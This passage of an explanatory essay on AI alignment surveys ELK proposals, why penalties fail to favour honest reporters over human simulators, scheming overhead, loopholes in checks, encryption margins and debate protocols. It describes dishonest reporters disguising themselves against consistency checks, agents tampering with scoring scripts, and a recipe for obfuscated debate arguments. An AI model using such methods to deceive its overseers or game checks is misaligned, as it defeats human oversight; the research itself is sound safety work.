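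Christiano and colleagues work out one case in detail with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead and change according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules by which objects behave, and they argue that the length of these rules grows more slowly, so the simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

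Designers could penalize reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator would work with almost any predictor because it reads only the video, while a direct translator depends on the details of one predictor and would produce gibberish with another. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. This is easy if the description is short, which it can be even for a predictor with an enormous number of nodes. A model of atoms, for example, has a short description because all the atoms obey the same few laws.

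### Penalizing computation time

Designers could instead penalize the computation a reporter needs to answer a question. A human simulator has to reason through a person's whole view of a scene to answer even one simple question, while a direct translator may be able to look the answer up. But looking it up can also take a lot of computation. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question may require reading a large number of them, which adds up even if each takes very little work.

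Suppose a human simulator always needs 10⁹ operations to answer a question, and a direct translator needs 10 operations per node in the predictor. Capability here means the size of the predictor.

| Nodes in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁷ operations | 10⁹ operations | 100 |
| 10⁷ | 10⁸ operations | 10⁹ operations | 10 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁹ operations | 10⁹ operations | 1 |
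| 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ operations | 10⁹ operations | 0.00001 |

The penalty selects the honest reporter when the predictor has fewer than 10⁸ nodes and the simulator when it has more. The order reverses because honest reporting takes more work as the predictor grows, not because simulation takes less. Making simulation take ten times as much work would move the crossing point to 10⁹ nodes, which a predictor that keeps doubling in size would reach a little more than three doublings after 10⁸.

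In practice, a crossing might come much later than a simple model suggests. Christiano and colleagues give a rough example of a method that works for a tidy predictor with up to 10⁹ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It might work for a messy, realistic predictor with up to 10¹², because most of its parameters would not belong to one unified model of the world.

The order might also never reverse. The predictor has already worked out what will happen in the vault, and the direct translator may be able to reuse the results. The simulator has to reconstruct events from what a person could observe, which could get harder as predictors handle more complicated scenes. If the simulator takes 1,000 operations per node and the translator still takes 10, the simulator needs 100 times as many operations at every size.

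The counterexample is that the reconstruction may not be that hard. If a simulator could reason perfectly within the human model using a fixed amount of computation, translation would again take more computation than simulation once the predictor was large enough. Christiano and colleagues think perfect reasoning is implausible because some problems can't be solved in a reasonable time, such as reading an encrypted message without the key. But the simulator has to solve such problems only if they come up in training and the translator gets them right. The translator might fail on an encrypted message too, because the predictor wouldn't have worked out its contents.

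The training questions would therefore have to be hard for a simulator but easy for a reporter that can use the predictor's results. Translation would also have to save more time than any other shortcut available to the simulator. For example, the simulator might reuse the model of human behavior that a good predictor already needs. Even so, Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample much less discouraging than the one against complexity penalties, and they do not rule out that a clever set of questions would work.

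They also consider penalizing the reporter for the parts of the predictor's calculation that it relies on. The predicted video comes at the end of that calculation. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that the robber takes the diamond, while a human simulator may need the whole video in case a clue, such as a rip in a fake screen, appears later.

But a predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a robber might first tamper with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and then steal the diamond only if he can do so without much risk. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe that the diamond is still there, even though the predictor hasn't yet worked out whether he will steal it. A reporter will therefore finish before the honest one if it stops as soon as it can show either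 that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is safe.

Penalties for slow computation might also discourage scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. A schemer has to do the same work as an honest system and also reason about its own goals and how to hide them. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses whether this extra computation becomes negligible in larger models. If the extra reasoning always takes 10⁹ operations, scheming takes 10% more computation than honest work on a task of 10¹⁰ operations, but only 0.0001% more on a task of 10¹⁵. Scheming always takes more computation, and a fixed penalty per operation would still count all 10⁹ extra operations. But if designers lower that penalty as models grow, so that the total stays about the same, the difference soon becomes too small to matter.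 Christiano and colleagues expect a solution for honest reporting to help with scheming as well, because both problems call for a penalty that favors an honest system over a dishonest one with the same score.

### Penalizing inconsistent answers

A human simulator considers each scene separately and gives the most believable answer for that scene. Designers could compare a reporter's answers for two scenes that are almost identical, except that a person can see the tampering in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that scene, it is probably simulating a person.

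Statistical patterns could reveal it too. Suppose the vault's system sometimes repeatedly accesses one place in the computer's memory, which can corrupt the camera's software. When this happens, the predictor gives a 49% chance that tampering will make the diamond look safe and a 1% chance that the vault will stop the robber, so the diamond looks safe in about 50% of these cases. People can see the memory access but don't understand it, so they put the chance of tampering at only 1% and would expect the diamond to look safe about 2% of the time.

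A direct translator reports tampering in 49% of these cases and successful protection in 1%. A human simulator starts from the predicted videos, half of which show a safe diamond. A person would find tampering and real protection equally good explanations for such a video, so the simulator gives each a probability of about 25% overall. It almost never reports both, because either one would explain the video, but if they were independent they would occur together about 6% of the time. Designers could penalize reporters for this unnatural pattern.

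A reporter that optimized only for its score would then have to keep its false answers consistent across many scenes without knowing which ones the designers will compare. Honest answers all draw on the same predictor, so they might take the least work. Similarly, in complexity theory, a weak checker can verify far more claims by questioning two parties who can't communicate than by questioning one, because the two would have to agree beforehand on a story that holds up under any pair of questions.

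The counterexample is a reporter that simulates both a person's beliefs and a consistency check. It starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for patterns that people would find suspicious, and adjusts the answers to remove those patterns. This requires information about the direction in which people's expectations are wrong. Getting that information by running the full predictor on many scenes would take a lot of computation, possibly more than honest translation.

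A smaller model might be good enough for the dishonest reporter, however. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human model of size N, an intermediate model of size 2N and a predictor of size 10¹² × N. If compute is proportional to model size, a million runs of the intermediate model take about 1/500,000 of the compute of one run of the predictor. The dishonest reporter could use the intermediate model to find people's errors and still need far less compute than a translator that has to read the whole predictor. Its answers might even look more consistent than honest ones, because people's expectations contain errors and honest answers don't always fit those expectations.

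Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight." They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth, but they don't prove this or show that an intermediate model would always be available. They think it quite possible that some check would give honest translation a large advantage in computation.

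Penalties might help even if the reporter with the lowest penalty is dishonest. If that reporter had to translate honestly as one step in producing its dishonest answers, designers might be able to extract that step and use it alone. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties could bring this about.

### Whether honest translation has a maximum cost

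The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that if honest translation can be arbitrarily complex, the problem has no practical solution, because no training process can find a reporter of unlimited complexity. He thought a solution would need an argument that the complexity is bounded. Christiano replied that the translator's complexity could grow without limit as predictors grow, but not relative to the predictor's own complexity. He saw some hope that, if a predictor "knows" a fact only when it uses that fact to make better predictions, the translator would need no more complexity than the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on the human model.

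Such a limit would make an honest reporter more practical to build, but it wouldn't preserve the hardness margin. A translator whose description is as long as the predictor's stays within Christiano's limit, but becomes more complex than a fixed-size simulator once the predictor is large enough. To keep the order from reversing, designers would need the translator to stay simpler than the simulator, not just simpler than the predictor. Some protocols for debates between AI systems instead try to limit the resources the honest strategy needs.

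The limit also covers only what the predictor uses. A predictor might represent the diamond's position and the vault's walls without computing whether the diamond is inside. The translator would have to compute that itself, and other questions could require much more extra computation.

### Proposals that tried to restore the margin

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by overcoming all the counterexamples the center had described. The center then gave a new counterexample to each main family of winning proposals.

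Many of the center's counterexamples assume that simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. A human simulator gives the same answers whenever two videos are the same, so several people suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. But a simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. Others wanted to detect a simulator by checking whether its calculations help to predict human behavior, but a scrambled version of the simulator could pass that test. Both disguises take extra work. A simulator that starts out much simpler and faster than the translator can do this work and keep its advantage, but if the initial gap were small, the extra work might be enough to make honesty the better option.

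Proposals that reward a reporter for giving useful information to another AI system make the simulator's task harder. The simulator could hide the information in the wording of its answers, but designers can limit that freedom and require consistent answers. It would then have to encode the information in a believable account of the world, for example in details of events that no camera can see. The Alignment Research Center considered it a substantial further assumption that a reporter could do this efficiently, and awarded prizes to proposals that forced the Center to make that assumption.

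Another winning idea is to train a series of gradually more capable predictors, with a reporter for each, and penalize the complexity of the change from one reporter to the next rather than the complexity of each whole reporter. Suppose a human simulator takes 10⁹ bits to describe and a direct translator takes 10 bits per predictor node. If each predictor has 10⁷ more nodes than the last, updating the translator takes 10⁸ bits, while switching to a simulator takes 10⁹. The honest update is ten times simpler at every step, even after the whole translator is much more complex than a simulator.

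This depends on the predictor changing gradually. The center's counterexample is a predictor that develops a completely new way of representing the world, such as moving from individual cells to whole objects in the Game of Life. The predictor could give the new method very little weight at first and slowly rely on it more, so its predictions would change smoothly, but the reporter would need a complete translator for the new method from the start. If the new method has 5 × 10⁸ nodes, that translator takes 5 × 10⁹ bits, while a simulator for just this part takes a fifth as many. The reporter might then be honest about some of the predictor's information and simulate a person for the rest.

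Christiano and colleagues suggested that designers who had to act without a proven method could train many reporters with different penalties and data, then treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter detected tampering. One direct translator in the group may be enough, so not every penalty has to favor honest reporting. The approach does require that designers not reward reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing, since either reward could produce false warnings. They thought it might work for predictors that reason in fairly simple ways, but that without further research it would almost certainly fail for large models that carry out their own learning or planning internally.

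## Gaps between easy and hard in universal search and encryption

The length of a description depends on the language, so penalizing a reporter's complexity can give different results in different languages. The same is true of any ranking of solutions from easy to hard. A search method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973 makes it possible to work out how much such a ranking can change between searchers.

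### Levin's universal search

Universal search works on any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all possible programs side by side and stops when one prints an answer that passes the check. Each program is a string of bits, and a program of l bits gets 2^(−l) of the running time. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. These shares add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another.

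If a program needs t steps, including the check, the cost of finding it is about

2^l · t steps

Adding one bit to a program's length doubles the number of steps the search needs to find it, and so does doubling the program's running time t. The search needs about a billion steps to find a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps. It would find a 30-bit program equally soon only if that program finished in a single step.

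With I for the intended solution and L for the loophole, the hardness margin is

M = 2^(l_L − l_I) · t_L / t_I

A faster computer finishes the steps sooner but doesn't change M. The capability that matters here is the searcher's language, which represents the concepts it already has, because a searcher can try something early if its language has a short name for it.

### How far a new language can move the margin

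Suppose two searchers use different languages, and the length of the shortest program for any solution differs by at most k bits between the two. Such a k exists for any two general-purpose languages because a programmer can write an interpreter in each one that runs programs from the other. Putting the interpreter in front of a program adds a fixed number of bits, so k is at most the length of the longer interpreter.

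The margin falls most if the new language makes the loophole k bits shorter and the intended solution k bits longer. The difference between their lengths then falls by 2k bits. Leaving running times aside,

M₁ / 2^(2k) ≤ M₂ ≤ M₁ · 2^(2k)

where M₁ and M₂ are the margins in the two languages. If k is 10, the margin can change by a factor of about a million at most. A margin of a trillion would still be about a million in the second language, but a margin of 1,000 could reverse. In general, the intended solution stays easier for both searchers if the margin for either one is above 2^(2k).

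Accounting for running times loosens the bound. If changing the language can also slow any program by a factor of up to s, the margin can change by a factor of up to 2^(2k) · s².

The bound holds but is often useless in practice. With an interpreter of only 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, it guarantees the order only for margins above 2^16,000. No computer could carry out even 2^200 steps, so a loophole harder than the task by such a margin would be out of reach anyway. The bound is useful when two searchers have similar concepts, which makes k small.

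### How learned concepts can reverse the order

Suppose the intended solution takes 20 bits to express and the loophole takes 60, with equal running times. One searcher would then take 2^40, or about a trillion, times as long to find the loophole. A second searcher has learned concepts that let it express the intended solution in 18 bits and the loophole in 15, so it would find the loophole in one-eighth of the time it needs for the intended solution.

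The bound still holds. The loophole became 45 bits shorter, so k is at least 45, and the bound allows the margin to change by a factor of at least 2^90, which is more than the actual factor of 2^43.

A library of stored routines could produce a change like this. A searcher with 1,024 routines can name any of them in 10 bits. If one routine makes a program exit early and report success, the searcher may need only 5 more bits to specify where to use it, whereas the first searcher had to build the same trick from scratch. Stored routines for sorting data or reading files shorten honest programs in the same way, so the margin could also widen, depending on which routines the searcher has learned.

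No language can make every program short. The shares of running time can't add up to more than 1, so a searcher that gives some programs more time has to give others less. Designers who controlled what a searcher learned could try to reserve the short descriptions for honest solutions. This would be difficult to do with a coding agent, because much of what it needs to know about tests to write good software would also help it cheat on them.

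Even two searchers using the same language can find the loophole and the intended solution in opposite orders if they weigh length and running time differently. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues point out in *Frontier Search* that there is sometimes good reason to favor short programs much more than fast ones, or the reverse. Suppose the intended solution has 30 bits and takes 2^10 steps, while the loophole has 20 bits and takes 2^30 steps. Levin's search needs about 1,000 times less computation to find the intended solution than to find the loophole. A searcher that tries the shortest programs first, and lets each one run for up to 2^30 steps, reaches the loophole before it tries any 30-bit program.

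### Encryption and the length of a key

Designers of encryption can widen its margins almost at will. In the simplest kind, two people share a secret key, a random string of n bits, and use it to scramble and unscramble messages. The intended way to read a message is to use the key. An attacker with no better method has to try keys one by one, up to 2^n of them. Trying a wrong key takes about as much work as using the right one, so the margin is about 2^n.

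The number n is a security parameter, which designers raise to make attacks harder. Raising it adds little work for users. In AES, the US encryption standard, doubling the key from 128 to 256 bits increases the rounds of scrambling from 10 to 14 but squares the number of possible keys. Ten more bits multiply the number of keys by 1,024, which offsets an attacker who is 1,000 times faster. If attackers' computers doubled in speed every year, 64 extra bits would offset 64 years of progress. By comparison, in the earlier example with halving times of 4 and 6 months, making a loophole ten times harder gained only about 40 months.

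The difficulty of guessing a random key doesn't depend on how much the searcher knows, because learned concepts don't help. In any language the attacker chooses before the users draw their key, at most one key in a million has a description 20 or more bits shorter than the key itself, because there are too few short descriptions to cover more keys.

But it covers only guessing. The attacker also has the scrambled message and may have a method for working out the key from it. The program for such a method can be short even though the key is random, so the difficulty of finding the key this way depends almost entirely on the program's running time t. A short program can try every key in turn, with a t of about 2^n. The margin is safe only if no program can find the key much faster.

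The one-time pad removes this risk by encrypting each message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Every message of that length is then equally compatible with what the attacker sees, so no amount of computation can reveal which one was sent. Most systems use shorter keys because sharing such long ones in advance is impractical.

### Shor's algorithm and RSA

RSA, a widely used encryption method, lets people send secret messages without sharing a key first. The recipient multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product, N. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message, but decrypting it efficiently requires the primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from N is very hard for ordinary computers.

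Mathematicians have already found ways to factor numbers much faster than by trying every possible divisor, which is why RSA keys are so long. In slides on NIST's standards, Regenscheid (2026) rates RSA with a 3,072-bit key at 128 bits of security against ordinary computers, meaning an attack takes about as much work as trying 2^128 keys. The faster methods reduced the security margin of any given key, but designers could restore it by using longer keys.

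In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster method for quantum computers, which calculate with qubits that can be in combinations of 0 and 1. It has three steps:

1. Choose a number a that has no factor in common with N.
2. Find the smallest r for which a^r leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N.
3. If r is even, find the largest factor that N shares with a^(r/2) − 1 and the largest it shares with a^(r/2) + 1. These are often the two primes. If not, start again with another a.

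For example, if N = 15 and a = 7, dividing 7, 7², 7³ and 7⁴ by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, so r is 4. Since 7² is 49, the third step uses 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with it is 5.

An ordinary computer can quickly do every step except the second, finding r. For a 2,048-bit N, r can have nearly as many digits as N, so searching for it directly would take far too long. A quantum computer can find r in a number of operations that grows only as a power of the key length, n. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) describes a version in which that number grows roughly as n³.

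This means designers can no longer widen the margin by lengthening the key, their usual remedy. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) estimates about 6.5 billion basic logic operations for a 2,048-bit key and 270 billion for an 8,192-bit key. The attacker therefore needs about 42 times as many operations for a key four times as long, while the legitimate user needs about 64 times as much work to decrypt a message with ordinary methods of multiplication.

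Methods with a shared secret key do much better. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for finding such a key, needs about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n for an n-bit key, so doubling the key length restores the old margin. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST believes its approved shared-key methods still offer adequate protection if they have at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers.

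### How close an attack on RSA is

Nobody has built a quantum computer that could factor a 2,048-bit key, but estimates of the qubits and time needed have fallen steeply. In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå estimated that it would take 20 million noisy (error-prone) qubits running for 8 hours. Multiplying qubits by running time gives a total about a hundredth of that in comparable earlier estimates. Gidney's 2025 estimate was under a million noisy qubits running for less than a week. Jacobs, in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, attributes the drop to better algorithms and better error correction. The estimated requirements for an attack can therefore fall before anyone builds better hardware.

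Several estimates from 2026 are lower still. In February, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) proposed a design with about 100,000 qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that this design would take nearly a month to run and relies on connections between qubits that are very hard to build. In May, *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) described a design that uses individual atoms as qubits.

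*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), published in October, gives the lowest of these estimates. It estimates that 22,593 cat qubits, which are designed to make one type of error very rare, could factor a 2,048-bit key in 3.14 days, and that about 611,000 could do it in 1.25 hours. These numbers are not directly comparable with Gidney's, because cat qubits are different devices and the estimate depends on how well they work at scale.

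In October 2026, NIST published its final plan for replacing RSA and similar methods. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), NIST will deprecate these methods after 2030, which means organizations may keep using them if they accept the risk, and will disallow them under its standards after 2035. The most sensitive US federal systems have only until the end of 2030 to adopt new methods of agreeing on secret keys, and until the end of 2031 to adopt new digital signatures, which show who issued a message and whether anyone has changed it. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that deprecation after 2030 applies to every approved key size, so organizations can't avoid it by choosing a longer RSA key.

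These dates may become earlier. On December 3, 2026, NIST (2026) urged organizations to switch faster because of rapid progress in AI and quantum computing. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that the agency plans a faster timeline but has not announced new dates.

The plan starts years before the threat because attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The margin therefore has to hold against every attacker who appears while the data is still sensitive. Past changes of encryption method took 10 to 20 years.

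### Margins lost to new mathematics

Shor's algorithm needs a quantum computer, but some margins have disappeared on ordinary computers. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE, an encryption candidate designed to withstand quantum computers, in under an hour on a single ordinary computer. Their attack used Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about elliptic curves, as Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm* recounts. Kani's work had nothing to do with encryption. The attack became easy once someone connected the two fields, much as the loophole in the earlier example went from 60 bits to 15.

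In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a result that left today's margin intact but cast doubt on its growth. An unreleased version of its Claude model had found a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the methods NIST has chosen to replace RSA. These problems involve structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size n but far more slowly than 2^n. For example, when n doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, n^(log₂ n) rises from about 2^99 to 2^120, while 2^n rises from 2^1,000 to 2^2,000.

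At the key sizes in use, the new attack is much slower than older ones. Researchers who reviewed it told NPR that it would take a quantum computer with more qubits than there are atoms in the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). But The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that outside cryptographers concluded that if designers scaled the standards up in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. The cryptographers also expected improvements to the attack soon.

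In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic described the result as a limited sign that structured lattices might have other weaknesses. It also said that three other papers it released that day had raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. A more capable searcher can therefore also strengthen the case for a margin by looking hard for an attack and finding none.

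The outside cryptographers recommended combining methods that rely on different mathematics. An attacker then has to break all of them, which is at least as hard as breaking the strongest one, whereas an optimizer can use whichever loophole is easiest. Combining methods helps only if no single discovery breaks them all. Adding more constraints to prevent a takeover had the same limitation.

### Where encryption stops being a good model

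Encryption gives only one of two parties the key. The margin is how much harder it is to read the same message without the key than with it. When an AI system looks for a way to pass a check, a single optimizer searches for both the intended solution and the loophole, using the same knowledge. The designer has no key to give it that makes only the intended solution easy to find.

Designers can still use secrets to block particular loopholes. A separate machine could run the tests and sign the results with a secret key, so that an agent would have to try something like 2^128 possibilities to forge a pass. But if the agent needs only 100 hours to find the key in a badly protected file, or 10 hours to write a program that recognizes the test inputs, the quickest loophole takes 10 hours.

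Hidden test cases, such as those in *EvilGenie*, are closer to an encryption key, because keeping them secret favors honest work. But the advantage lasts only while the cases stay hidden, and secrecy doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the scoring script. Debate protocols are designed to give honest debaters an advantage without relying on a secret.

Cryptographers can also define exactly what counts as a break. In a standard definition, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, the defender encrypts one at random, and the attacker guesses which one. The encryption method is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can be right noticeably more than half the time. This definition lets researchers set public challenges and recognize a successful attack.

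Nobody has a comparable definition of a loophole for most AI tasks, because it would require a full description of what the designer wanted. Designers who had that description could use it as the check. Without it, they can't calculate how hard the easiest loophole is to find, and they may not notice when a system has found one. Even in encryption, the definition covers only the attacks people thought to include. Attackers have recovered keys without solving the mathematical problem, by measuring how long a device takes to decrypt messages or how much power it uses.

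Apart from special cases such as the one-time pad, the security of encryption is an assumption. Proving it would require showing that every possible attack is slow, including attacks nobody has invented. *Computational Intractability* (Demaine, Gasarch and Hajiaghayi, 2025), a textbook on showing that problems are hard, devotes whole chapters to results that depend on unproven conjectures. The best-known conjecture, P ≠ NP, implies that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved quickly. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that RSA is secure, because factoring might still be easy.

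In November 2026, rumors spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported that Anthropic's papers did not concern RSA. But no theorem rules out a fast factoring method. On December 2, US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) adds that the agencies did not name the systems and saw no immediate, widespread threat.

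The main evidence for these assumptions is that skilled people have tried to break the methods and failed. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that attempts to break encryption with the best AI models should be encouraged, because only such attempts can make people trust it more. Designers of AI tasks could likewise have the strongest available system search a check for loopholes before they rely on it. A failed search would be weaker evidence than in encryption, because the searchers would have no exact definition of success. It also would not rule out that the next, more capable system would find a loophole.

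## Debate protocols that bound the cost of honesty

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about a question before a judge who may know far less than either of them. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The aim is to give honest AI systems an advantage that, unlike an encryption key, doesn't depend on a secret.

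The intended solution is to win the debate with a true answer, and the loophole is to win it with a false one. A single system trained to convince people could learn to tell them whatever they find believable, like the human simulator in the diamond vault. In a debate, it also has to beat an opponent that is rewarded for exposing its mistakes.

For example, two debaters are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point without the debaters.

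Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that held at every level of capability, debate would keep favoring honesty as models improved, because a better liar would always face a better opponent. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting. They warn that a much stronger debater may tell lies that the other can't refute, so they suggest using the same model on both sides.

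A debate can also check a computation that is far too long for the judge to run. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. With perfect play, debates of this kind can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation took exponentially long. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

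In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit, then took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater beat every possible lie on 88.9% of the images, but on only 74.4% when the liar could change its digit during the game.

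### Lies that nobody can locate

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that human debaters often couldn't find the flaw in an argument even when they knew that its conclusion was false. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their recipe for such an argument is roughly as follows:

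1. Start with the false answer and choose a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.
2. Make sure that the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would support the answer if it were true.
3. Argue for the subclaim, and repeat the process many times.

If ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand. The dishonest debater therefore almost certainly has some false claims to build on, but neither side has to know which claims are false.

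Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into two parts, then splits whichever part its opponent challenges, and continues for 20 rounds. The debater writes only 20 splits, but the full argument would have about a million steps, with just one of them wrong. An opponent that can't tell which part contains the flaw will reach the wrong step in about one debate in a million. Finding it for certain could mean checking all million steps. Each additional round adds one split for the dishonest debater but doubles the number of steps to search.

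The judge can't distrust every long argument, because true answers may need them too. A dishonest opponent can claim that a sound million-step argument has a mistake somewhere, without saying where. If the judge checks 1,000 random steps, the sound argument always passes, but an argument of the same length with one flawed step also passes 99.9% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, since it looks so different from an honest one. But they could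 construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no way to distinguish these from honest ones.

The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had around 30 subclaims each when less than half of the argument was written. At the final steps, the largest disagreement between the debaters was 96% against nearly 100%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. The debaters were people arguing about physics, so the results don't show how often trained AI systems would argue this way, but they do provide a practical case in which lying was easier than refuting the lie.

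### Making the liar write everything down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid this problem by not letting a debater leave steps unwritten. Let T be the number of steps in a complete argument that a careful person could check from beginning to end. Some steps may be calculations, while others may need human judgment, such as whether a medical study has a serious flaw. In the simplest version:

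1. The first debater writes out all T steps.
2. The second debater reads them and points to one that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, and the debater who is right about it wins.

For an argument of T steps, the theorem limits the honest debater's work, whichever side it is on, to a constant multiple of T log T operations. If the argument has a million steps, T log₂ T is about 20 million. The judge needs much less time and a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest debater wins every time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

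A stronger liar doesn't increase the honest debater's computation, because the liar still has to commit to T steps. However long it spends choosing them, at least one must be wrong if the conclusion is false, and the honest debater can find it by checking the steps in order. The liar also can't hide the flaw in an argument too long to write out. For example, it can't claim to have shown that RSA-2048 has no factors by ruling out each possible one, because that would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. If the liar is the second debater, it loses because any step it challenges in a sound argument passes the check.

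L(c) is infinite and I(c) stays near T log T, so the hardness margin never falls to zero. The constraints and training penalties could not guarantee this.

Arguing honestly takes more work as questions get harder, because harder questions usually need longer arguments. T is the length of an argument that people can check, which may be much longer than the AI system's own reasoning. If a system can reach an answer in 1,000 steps using concepts that people don't have, but the version for people takes a billion, arguing honestly takes at least a million times as much work as just answering. Barnes and Christiano note that experts can be justifiably confident in many answers that they couldn't explain step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. The theorem doesn't help when the full argument for an answer is too long to write.

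### When human judgments vary

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which each human judgment is yes with some probability. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose the first debater excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would say it has a serious flaw. If the second debater objects, human raters look at the study. The first debater wins if the share who say it has a serious flaw is close enough to 75%.

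In this version, the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of debates, but repeating the debate can raise its chance of winning overall. An honest debater with a 60% chance in each of 101 independent debates wins the majority about 98% of the time.

This guarantee depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human judgment, which the theorem measures with a number K. If the probability of every judgment changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times 0.1 percentage points. The required number of human judgments grows with K². In an argument of 1,000 steps that all have to be right, K could be near 1,000, requiring about a million times as many judgments as when K is 1.

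Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. That number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and a more careful design might reduce it. But the "constant amount" of human judgment in the theorem could still be more than people can provide in practice.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that those judgments define the truth. If people consistently get a question wrong, a debater can use their mistake to defend a false conclusion, and the judge's check will support it. A more capable debater may be better at finding such questions, so the margin could shrink here even though the theorem remains true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate a judge who is wrong about some questions.

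### Estimating the flaw instead of finding it

Requiring complete arguments gives up the main advantage of the original proposal, in which the debaters could explore a small part of an argument too large to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to recover it. They replace the two similar debaters with a prover, which defends an answer, and an estimator, which only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

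1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability for the answer.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim.
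5. In the last round, human judgment decides how far off the estimator was.

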